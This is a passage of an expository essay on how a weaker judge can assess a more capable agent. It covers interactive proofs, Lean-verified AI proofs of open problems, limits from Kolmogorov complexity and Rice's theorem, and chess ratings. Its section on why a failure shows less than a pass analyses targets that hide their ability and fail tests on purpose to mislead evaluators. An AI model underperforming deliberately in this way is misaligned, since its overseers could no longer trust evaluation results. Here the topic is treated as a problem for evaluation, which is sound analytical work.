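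A target that falsely claimed 12 would have to start with a wrong formula, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at one point at most, so a wrong formula almost always gives a wrong number at a random x. At x = 5, 6x + 3 gives 33 instead of 23. The target must then send another wrong formula to justify 33, and the judge will almost certainly find the error when it calculates the last value itself. With 30 variables, the sum has over a billion terms, but the judge needs only 30 rounds. Shamir turned questions such as the one about Hex into claims about huge expressions made of sums and products, which a judge can check in a similar way.

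The protection against false claims holds however intelligent the target is, as long as the target doesn't know the judge's random choices in advance. In the graph test, the coin tosses must stay secret throughout. In the sum test, each number must stay secret until the target has sent its formula. The theorem also covers only precisely stated problems and assumes the target can do the calculation, which could take longer than the age of the universe.

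Questioning helps even the simple machines in Yampolskiy's argument. Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1992 that a machine with a fixed number of states, if it can reread its input and toss coins in secret, can use questioning to check the answer to any problem that an ordinary computer could solve in exponential time. The exchange may be impractically long, but the proof shows that a machine's limits when working alone are a poor guide to what it can recognise by asking questions.

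### Open problems in mathematics

People now set AI systems checkable problems, including some that nobody has solved. Each problem in Epoch AI's *Open Problems* requires finding a particular mathematical object, such as a curve with certain properties, so that a specially written program can check any object the target proposes. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. Checking programs can also be unreliable. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions.

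Adamczewski and Bloom therefore ask for formal proofs. Their set contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them for difficulty and interest from 652 unsolved problems on his website, which collects questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The target has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing out mathematical arguments in full. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Another program confirms that the target has proved exactly the original statement and has assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without this second check, the target could redefine a word so that the conjecture became trivial, or assume the result.

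In the first trial, five models had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. The total has since risen quickly, reaching 17 by 29 October according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That total counts solutions by any person or machine, and many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

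In further attempts with more money, Astra also settled the oldest problem in the set, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Doubling each time gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a set of *n* numbers. Erdős conjectured that this could not be improved by more than some fixed factor. Astra disproved this by showing that for large enough sets the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

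A more famous case followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, which is far too much for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

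Within a day, people who couldn't have read the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis knew it was correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel and checking the theorems with a second, independently written kernel. Neither found an error. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran two independent checkers, which took about 28 minutes and 3 minutes. People still had to check that the Lean statement was the Riemann Hypothesis, but the statement is short enough to read.

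Yampolskiy had warned that a superintelligence's explanations might be too long for anyone to survey. This proof was too long to survey, but people still recognised that it was right. Understanding it is harder. Rubinstein's guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. A few days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed the same kinds of check.

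The judge still has to trust a machine, but it has much better grounds for doing so than a patient who relies on a doctor's reputation. Unlike a language model, the kernel is a small program that people wrote and can inspect. Different programmers have written versions of it in different languages, so one bug is unlikely to affect them all. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

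### What the judge can credit to the target

A correct proof has to reach the judge before it is worth anything. OpenAI said in October that a model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of what physicists call Yang–Mills theory. As Hindustan Times reports, it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others can examine it, the claim rests on OpenAI's word. (Cryptographers do have methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, by which an agent can show that it has a formal proof without revealing it.)

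The judge also has to know what the check covered. OpenAI released a written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a Lean version of it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the result probably stands, but the Lean check didn't establish that the written proof is correct.

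Formal checking matters because unchecked proofs contain mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its release after one day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results in the release had a Lean version.

A correct proof doesn't show who deserves the credit. Alpöge chose the direction of the work on the Riemann Hypothesis, though he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, so the proof is evidence about the two of them together. It also doesn't rule out that humans could have done it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it when Alpöge made his announcement.

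The judge also needs to know about the target's failures. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, which is still remarkable but less impressive given the number of attempts. Some problems have also stayed open only because few people tried them. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with slight changes to well-known methods. A judge that wants evidence that a target is ahead of people should choose problems on which able people have already spent years.

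A target that passes has shown ability at that kind of problem. Commentators on Alpöge's proof disagree about how much more it implies. Yudkowsky called the Riemann Hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Models have failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees, which is some reason for caution about inferring wider ability. A judge can get better evidence by setting checkable problems of many different kinds, such as designing a lighter bridge, compressing a file or predicting the shape of a molecule. But for all of these problems, somebody could say exactly what counts as success.

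### Goals without a quick check

For many important goals, though, a proposed answer is hard to check. Suppose an agent recommends a reform of the pension system and promises that people will be better off in 40 years. The judge can check the arithmetic today but not how people will respond to the reform, and even after 40 years it won't know how they would have lived without it. It may also disagree with the agent about what "better off" means. An agent could be far better than any human at giving such advice, and a human judge might have no quick way to tell.

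Mathematics has parts like this too. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems, and no program can check whether a question is good. Experts can also take a long time to decide whether a new proof contains an important idea or only repackages old ones.

Stronger agents can also check each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should debate a question in front of a human judge. If one gives a long argument, the other can point to the step it thinks is wrong, and the judge only has to examine that step. They showed that if both sides play optimally, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE this way. Yampolskiy finds such proposals surprising, because an advanced AI could adapt its explanations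 to a person's weaknesses and make false ones convincing. His worry is strongest where the disputed step is a matter of judgement. In the pension case, the debate may narrow to how willing people will be to work at 70, which the judge can't look up, whereas a debate about a proof can narrow to a line that anyone can check.

### Why a failure shows less than a pass

If the judge has chosen a hard problem and the answer hasn't leaked, a target can't pass by pretending and will rarely pass by luck. A pass therefore gives a lower bound on what the target can do. A failure doesn't give a comparable upper bound, because the target may be unable to solve the problem, may not care to, or may be hiding its ability.

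Even a target that is trying can fail at something within its reach. Adamczewski and Bloom's extra attempts with Astra, which had varying budgets and settings, show how much depends on the number of tries and the money available:

| Erdős problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
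| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A judge who stopped at $300 per problem would have missed three of the five. If Astra has a one in three chance of solving problem 548 on each attempt, it will fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time. But another 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced nothing, and the whole exercise cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original trial.

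The required form of an answer can also hide a model's ability, because the model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model solved in 18 pages of ordinary language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. The ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). At 40 lines a page, the factor here was about 1,700.

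Concealment is a bigger difficulty, because more testing may not help. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a target can solve a certain kind of problem. A target with the ability solves such a problem 90% of the time if it tries, and a target without it never does. Out of 1,000 such targets, 500 would have the ability. If all 1,000 try a problem, 50 of the targets with the ability will fail, and so will all 500 without it. A target that fails therefore has a 50 ÷ 550, or about 9%, chance of having the ability.

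Suppose instead that 40% of the able targets hide their ability and fail on purpose. That makes 200 deliberate failures. Of the 300 able targets that try, 30 fail, so 230 able targets fail in all. The probability that a target which failed has the ability is now

230 ÷ (230 + 500) ≈ 32%

The judge might set four more problems of the same kind. If every able target tries, the probability that the target has the ability falls to about 0.001% after five failures in a row. If 40% of able targets hide their ability, the probability falls only to about 29%, because those targets fail every time.

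| | All able targets try | 40% of able targets hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ability before testing | 50% | 50% |
| After one failure | 9% | 32% |
| After five failures | 0.001% | 29% |
| After one pass | 100% | 100% |

A more careful target could solve the easy problems and deliberately fail the hard ones, so that the judge thinks it has found the target's limit. People who evaluate AI systems already have to consider that a system may be underperforming on purpose.

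The judge can't tell from the test results alone how likely a target is to conceal its ability. That likelihood depends mostly on what the target expects to happen after the test. A target gains by passing if the judge gives more weight to the goals of more intelligent agents, but gains by failing if the judge restricts or attacks anything more capable than itself. In the example, if only 10% of able targets hid their ability, the probability that a target is able, given that it failed once, would be 16% instead of 32%.

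## Measuring the complexity of the other agent's program

A target that hides its ability can fail any test on purpose. A judge with a copy of the target's program might get round this, because it can study the program without the target's cooperation. Nobody can yet study a person's mind this way, but AI developers have complete copies of their systems. Several theorems limit what anyone can learn from a program. Most of them apply to every judge, including one far more intelligent than the target, so they do not prove that a weaker mind cannot recognise a stronger one.

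### A number that no program can calculate

A judge might try to measure the Kolmogorov complexity of the target's program, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. But no program can calculate this for every string of symbols. The proof is that anyone with such a program could use it to build something impossible.

Suppose the calculator is a million bits long. A programmer adds instructions to go through all strings in order of length, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds ten million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of up to ten million bits. The added instructions might take 1,000 bits, so the whole program is 1,001,000 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of ten million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the calculator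 can't exist.

Ordinary language has a similar paradox. The phrase "the smallest positive whole number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words" seems to name that number in fourteen words.

A judge can still show that a string is simple by finding a short program that prints it. File compression does this. If a 10-gigabyte file shrinks to 6 gigabytes, its complexity is at most 6 gigabytes plus the length of the program that unpacks it. To show that a string is complex, the judge would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run for an extremely long time, and the judge can't always tell whether they will ever print anything.

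A target could make itself look complex by filling a large file with zeros and encrypting it with a short password. Without the password, the file would look like noise, and compression wouldn't shrink it. The file's complexity would still be tiny, because a short program can write the zeros and encrypt them.

### Ten pounds of axioms

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved around 1970 that there is also a limit on what anyone can prove about complexity. His theorem concerns formal theories, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of reasoning written so precisely that a program can check every proof. For any such theory that includes basic arithmetic and proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the theory can't prove, of any particular string, that its complexity is greater than L, although this is true of infinitely many strings.

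The proof replaces the calculator with a search. A program goes through all possible proofs in the theory until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above L, and prints that string. Suppose the theory and the search instructions take 5,000 bits and L is 6,000. Writing 6,000 takes 13 more bits, so the program is about 5,013 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program of 6,000 bits or fewer can print. So it never finds one, and the theory contains no such proof.

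Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics* gives a more exact version, in which a theory of N bits cannot exhibit any object with a complexity above N + c. The constant c ranges from 735 to 2,359 bits across four versions of the theorem that use different programming languages.

Chaitin took this to mean that a theory's complexity measures its power. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) quotes him as wanting to say that nobody can derive "a twenty-pound theorem" from "ten pounds of axioms". This idea extends easily to agents. If a judge is a program, everything it can prove makes up a theory about as complex as the judge itself. So it seems no judge can prove that another program is much more complex than its own. If complexity were intelligence, an agent could never prove that another agent was more intelligent than itself.

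Logicians have objected to Chaitin's interpretation, but not to his proof. Michiel van Lambalgen argued in 1989 that the limit depends only on the part of a theory that deals with complexity, so a theory can become stronger in other ways while its limit stays the same. He pointed to an infinite series of increasingly strong theories, between ordinary arithmetic and set theory, that all have the same limit.

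A theory can also become more complex without becoming stronger. Someone could toss coins to choose thousands of very long numbers, and add an axiom for each one stating that it equals itself. The list would be extremely complex but would prove nothing new. Torkel Franzén also criticised the idea that theorems can't be more complex than their axioms. The axiom that every number equals itself is only a few words long, but it implies a separate statement about each number, including numbers that take billions of bits to describe.

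Raatikainen showed that the limit can be zero. He numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and defines a string's complexity as the lowest number of any program that prints it. For a given theory, he takes a program that searches the theory's proofs for one showing that some string has complexity above 0, and then prints that string. He renumbers the programs so that this one is number 0. If the theory contained such a proof, program 0 would print the string, so the string's complexity would be 0 and the theory would have proved something false. A theory that proves only true statements therefore can't prove that any string has complexity above 0.

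This works even for the set theory that underlies nearly all of mathematics. With that numbering, every weaker theory contained in it also has a limit of zero, so the limit doesn't show which theory is stronger. Raatikainen's numbering is artificial, like the rigged reference machines that Leike and Hutter used, and a sensible programming language would give a limit above zero. But van Lambalgen's objection doesn't need an artificial numbering. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), a survey, described Chaitin's interpretation as much criticised.

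A theory's complexity may still set an upper limit on what it can prove. In *Re: Chaitin*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, Raatikainen accepted that something like this might hold, but he didn't find it very interesting because he saw no correlation between a theory's complexity and its strength below that limit.

A bigger problem for someone judging an agent is that the limit doesn't depend on how the judge compares with the target. Suppose a mathematician uses the theory whose limit is 6,000 bits, the length of a 750-character message. Her brain is presumably far more complex than that, but she can't prove that any string's complexity is above 6,000 bits, even for strings much simpler than she is. A far more intelligent colleague who uses the same axioms can't do so either, and neither could the target if it used them to judge her.

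Even without a proof, a judge can be almost certain that a randomly generated string is complex, which is usually enough for practical decisions. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of n bits can be described in under n − 10 bits. If she tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results, the string has a more than 99.9% chance of having a complexity of at least 999,990 bits.

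This calculation relies on her knowing that the string came from coin tosses. Useful programs aren't produced that way, so a judge can't use the same calculation for the target's program. Data in that program may look random but be encrypted zeros.

### Complexity without intelligence

Even a judge who could measure complexity exactly wouldn't be measuring intelligence. A million coin tosses make a very complex string that does nothing. Adding a million random bits that a program never uses also makes the program more complex without changing how it behaves.

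Two strings can be about equally complex but differ greatly in value. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes a number called Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses will stop. The first 10,000 bits of Ω are about as complex as the results of 10,000 coin tosses, and look just as random. But someone who had them could work out, for every program of up to 10,000 bits, whether it ever stops.

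To find out from the first 10,000 bits of Ω which programs of up to that length eventually stop, one could run all possible programs side by side, adding 1/2ᵏ to a running total whenever a k-bit program stopped. Once the total agreed with Ω to 10,000 bits, any program of up to 10,000 bits that was still running would never stop, because stopping would push the total above Ω. This would settle many mathematical questions. For example, a short program can search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Knowing whether this program stops would show whether such a number exists. The method would take far too long to be practical, but it would eventually answer the question, which 10,000 coin tosses could not do.

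### Predicting everything up to a certain complexity

In one respect, ability does require complexity. Shane Legg, who defined the universal score with Hutter, studied programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. Each program receives the sequence so far, predicts the next symbol, and then receives the correct one. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It can use as much time, memory and data as it needs.

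Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. For any predictor, he constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one predicted. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at the start and then always expects the last symbol to repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

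| Sequence so far | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever, and the predictor is wrong every time.

A program can run a predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, generating a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. If reversing the predictions takes 50 extra bits, a 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 550 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits must therefore have a complexity of more than 950 bits. Guessing at random some of the time doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor will then do hardly better than a coin toss.

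Legg also showed that a predictor with a complexity only slightly above n is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs never print the next symbol, so Legg builds into the predictor the number of programs it should wait for. This number can be as large as the total number of programs, so writing it down takes about n bits, which make up most of the predictor's complexity.

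A judge can be much simpler than a target and still learn to predict it. A predictor needs to be about as complex as its target only if it must learn every sequence up to that level of complexity. Legg gives the example of a long random string followed by zeros for ever. The sequence can be as complex as one likes, but a predictor that always says 0 will learn it. If the random part has a million symbols, the predictor makes about 500,000 mistakes and then no more. A slightly better predictor that looks for repeats can learn a random string of any length that repeats for ever.

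A program can defeat a predictor without being intelligent, as a random number generator does. The predictor in the table fails on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, which a young child could continue.

The requirement also matters much less once computation time is considered. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to calculate, except perhaps for a few early symbols. So a sequence that only complex predictors can learn must have infinitely many symbols that each take at least 2ⁿ steps. For the 300th symbol, that would be about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. No target running on a real computer could keep producing such a sequence.

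Legg's short predictor is useless in practice for a similar reason. After seeing 100 symbols, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, one prediction would take about 2 × 10³⁵ years. With unlimited time, a very simple program can learn anything a real target could generate. But real agents differ in what they can work out in the time they have, and the complexity of their programs doesn't measure that.

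Legg also found a limit on proofs about powerful predictors. For any formal theory that proves only true statements, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the theory can't prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even though infinitely many programs do. He estimated m at around 1,000 for a reasonable theory and programming language.

The proof resembles Chaitin's. Suppose an 800-bit program searches for a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to 2,000, and prints the first predictor it finds such a proof for. That predictor would have a complexity of at most 800, because the program prints it. But it would need a complexity of about 2,000 to learn all those sequences, so the search can't succeed.

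Legg concluded that at some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental. He extended this to agents that learn from rewards, because they also have to predict the results of their actions. But the theorem limits weak and strong judges alike, since even a brilliant judge using the same theory couldn't find the proof. The proof would also have to cover sequences that no real computer could produce. A judge who only wants to know how well a target predicts the weather can compare its forecasts with the actual weather.

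### A detector for intelligence

A judge could try to work out directly whether a program is intelligent, instead of measuring its complexity. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that this may be impossible, and that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the question of which ones have it is undecidable, so no single program can answer it correctly for every case.

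The theorem follows from a result by Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of intelligence and an intelligent program called G. For any other program H, such as one that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, they could write a third program that runs H first and, if H stops, behaves like G. If H never stops, the third program never answers anything, so it isn't intelligent. The detector would therefore reveal whether any given H stops, which Turing proved impossible.

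Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will harm people. They replace G with instructions that harm people. They acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers. But they think these methods would be no use for a superintelligence, because it would take the whole state of the world as its input.

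Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to intelligence. The theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's outputs, and Fox thinks intelligence also depends on speed. He argues that if ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, its answers would have been just as good, but people would probably have thought it less intelligent.

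Fox presents the role of speed as a conjecture, and he doesn't claim that intelligence is decidable. Some properties that depend on more than outputs are easy to check, such as the number of internal states in an idealised machine. Others are undecidable, such as having a given number of states and stopping on every input. Fox concludes that nobody has proved intelligence undecidable, partly because nobody has defined it precisely enough.

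He is right about Rice's theorem, but a small change to the construction gets round his objection. Suppose an intelligent program must quickly answer questions of every length. We can then write a program that, when asked a question of n letters, first runs H for n steps. The program answers as well as G would if H hasn't stopped, and answers with nonsense if it has. This program is nearly as fast as G, and it answers questions of every length well only if H never stops. A detector that took speed into account would therefore also reveal whether H stops.

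But this definition of intelligence is too strict. If H stops after a trillion steps, the program gives nonsense answers only when a question has at least a trillion letters, and nobody would call it unintelligent for that. Suppose the judge cares only about questions no longer than a book, and wants each answer within an hour. The number of possible questions is then finite, and in principle another program could try them all. In practice there are far too many, so the judge has to try a sample, which is what an intelligence test does.

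A judge may still be able to assess a particular program even though the general problem is undecidable. As Fox notes, Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, not a correct answer about any one of them. For example, a program that stops immediately without printing anything is clearly not intelligent. The target could also provide a proof about its own program for the judge to check.

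To show how hard it is to predict programs, Alfonseca and colleagues describe busy beavers, very small machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before they stop. Their example also shows that a question can be undecidable in general and still be answered for a limited set of programs. The question of which machines are busy beavers is undecidable in general, but it has been answered for every machine with five states. In 2016 the best known five-state machine stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others might have beaten it, because nobody had proved that they ran for ever. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the known machine was a busy beaver. They wrote the proof in a language like Lean, so a computer could check it.

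Rice's theorem also applies however intelligent the judge is. If the judge is a program, there are some programs it will either classify wrongly or never finish classifying. Those programs don't have to be more intelligent than the judge, or intelligent at all.

### Programs that print programs

One theorem does depend on how the judge ranks against the target. Samuel Allen Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, ranks agents by how much they know about a certain family of programs. Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) starts the family with a program that stops at once and prints nothing, then adds any program that prints only members of the family. Each member's rank is the smallest number greater than the ranks of everything it prints.

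| Program | What it prints | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print("End") | The program of rank 0 | 1 |
| Print("Print("End")") | The program of rank 1 | 2 |
| A loop that prints these programs, and longer ones like them, for ever | Programs of rank 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | ω |
| A program that prints the loop | The loop | ω + 1 |

The loop prints programs of every finite rank, so its own rank must be greater than every whole number. Ordinals extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first ordinal greater than every whole number is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω × 2, and much later ω × ω.

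An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs it knows to be in the family. For example, an agent that knew this about every program of finite rank, but not about the loop, would be at level ω. If it learned that the loop was in the family too, it would move up to ω + 1.

Alexander argues that climbing this ladder takes some of the main components of intelligence. Someone who has written the programs of rank 0, 1 and 2 could continue one at a time for ever without reaching ω. To write the loop that reaches ω, they have to notice the pattern and generalise it, and going much further takes new ideas. If a program could list everything an agent knows, that agent cannot reach every rung.

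Alexander proved that if agent A knows agent B's program, and also knows that B is truthful, then A is at a higher level than B. Truthful here means that everything B claims to know is true. The proof goes as follows:

1. A knows B's program, so it can write a program P that prints everything B would ever identify as a member of the family.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so it knows that P prints only members of the family.
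3. A therefore knows that P is itself a member.
4. P's rank is greater than the rank of every program B identified, so it equals B's level.
5. A's level must be greater than P's rank, so it is greater than B's level.

If B is at level ω, for example, P has rank ω and A is at level ω + 1 or higher. A only has to copy B's program into P, not run it.

It follows that a judge at or below the target's level can't know both the target's program and that everything the target claims is true. This resembles Socrates' problem with the doctor. Suppose the target claims that some elaborate program is in the family, and the judge can't confirm it. The target may be more advanced than the judge, or it may be wrong, and the judge can't always tell which, even with a copy of the target's program.

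But the theorem applies to equals as well as superiors. An agent that knew its own program and its own truthfulness would have to be at a higher level than itself, which is impossible, so a judge can't vouch for an exact copy of itself either. Alexander also notes that one agent can be at a higher level than another without knowing the other's program and truthfulness. So a judge that can't vouch for a target can't conclude from this that the target is at a higher level.

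The theorem also leaves a weaker judge several ways to learn from the target. It can check the target's claims one by one when the target provides proofs. It can be 99% confident that the target is truthful, since the theorem only concerns knowledge. It can also trust a target whose program it doesn't know. Alexander gives the example of an agent that accepts a claim about ordinals because it trusts the mathematics professor who told it. If the professor is right, the agent reaches a higher level without working out the result itself.

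The theorem depends on strong idealisations. Alexander's agents never believe anything false, and they know every logical consequence of what they know. They list what they know for ever, in isolation, without observing or acting. To apply the measure to real agents, Alexander imagines cutting off their senses and ordering them to list facts for eternity. He admits that some might refuse, make mistakes or state falsehoods out of spite. He also accepts that a single scale probably can't capture all of intelligence.

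In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. He accepts that an agent at a lower level may be faster and better at solving problems than one at a higher level. An agent could also know a great deal about ordinals and still negotiate badly, so the level is a poor guide to strategic weight.

Alexander also applies the theorem to machines that design other machines. A designer that works alone presumably knows the new machine's program. If it also knows that the new machine is truthful, the new machine must be at a lower level. A series of machines designed in this way, each by the one before, would have to end, because the levels are ordinals and ordinals can't keep decreasing for ever. Alexander sees this as a reason to doubt that machines will keep designing more intelligent machines. He allows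 an exception when two designers each write part of the program and keep that part secret from the other, since neither knows the whole program.

But designers often know a machine's program without knowing that the machine is truthful. Developers of language models have complete copies of their models, and the models still make false statements. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the developers are at a higher or lower level than their models.

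## Whether the more capable agent wins

If a judge can't tell how capable a target is by reading its program, it can make the target compete against other agents and count the wins. The judge only has to understand the rules. Someone who learned chess yesterday can find out which of two grandmasters is stronger by watching enough of their games, because they can recognise checkmate. This method works only if the more capable agent usually wins. Whether more capable agents usually win also matters for strategic weight, because a planner wants to know who would prevail.

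### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Yudkowsky could predict that his friend would reach the airport without predicting the turns, and he applies the same idea to chess. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what he is predicting when he calls Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. He would guess the same next move for both players, the one he thinks is best, but he expects Kasparov to win.

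Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about AI alignment, compares Deep Blue with a random player. Suppose someone gives a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The person's forecast is the same for both programs, but an unlikely move by Deep Blue probably has a merit that the person missed, while an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So a weak judge can learn something about a target by noting whether the target's position gets better or worse after its surprising moves.

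Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent "efficient" relative to a judge in some domain if the judge can't systematically predict any of the agent's real errors there. The share prices of large companies are roughly efficient. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which will rise by 10% next month. The article considers a modern chess program efficient relative to an ordinary person, so a person who thinks one of the program's moves is a mistake should conclude that they have misjudged the position.

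An agent can be efficient without being superior. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is efficient relative to everyone, but is no better than an adult who also plays perfectly. An agent can also be far stronger than the judge and still make some mistakes the judge can predict. A commenter on Arbital's article objected that very little depends on whether an agent is smarter than people in every way. That seems right for strategic weight, since an agent can win a conflict despite making errors its opponent can see.

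### Turning results into ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual way of measuring a chess player's strength from results. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

| A's lead in rating points | A's expected score per game |
|---|---|
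| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If that number is 20, a player with a 200-point lead gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat. Over many games, these changes correct ratings that were wrong at first. The expected score combines wins and draws, so *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a post on the chess site Lichess, also estimates the draw rate.

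One game is weak evidence about who is stronger. *Harika Dronavalli stuns world No 24 Awonder Liang at Grenke Freestyle Open* (The Bridge, 2026) reports that Harika, with a classical chess rating of 2470, beat Liang, with 2718. By Elo's formula, a player rated 248 points below their opponent should score about 0.19 per game, so such results will happen fairly often. If there are no draws, a player with a 200-point lead wins a single game 76% of the time and the majority of five games 91% of the time.

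A match can be too short to show which player is better. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) reports that Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to it 3½–2½ in 1997. If two equal players draw half their games, 77% of their six-game matches will still have a winner. The 1997 result alone was therefore weak evidence that the machine was the better player, though later programs are undoubtedly better than humans.

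### Playing without a rook

If the target wins every game, the judge learns only that it is much stronger. A handicap can show how much stronger, because the judge can increase it until the two sides score equally. Grandmasters now need handicaps against chess programs, and the developers of one such program, Leela Chess Zero, run versions that start without a knight, a rook or the queen.

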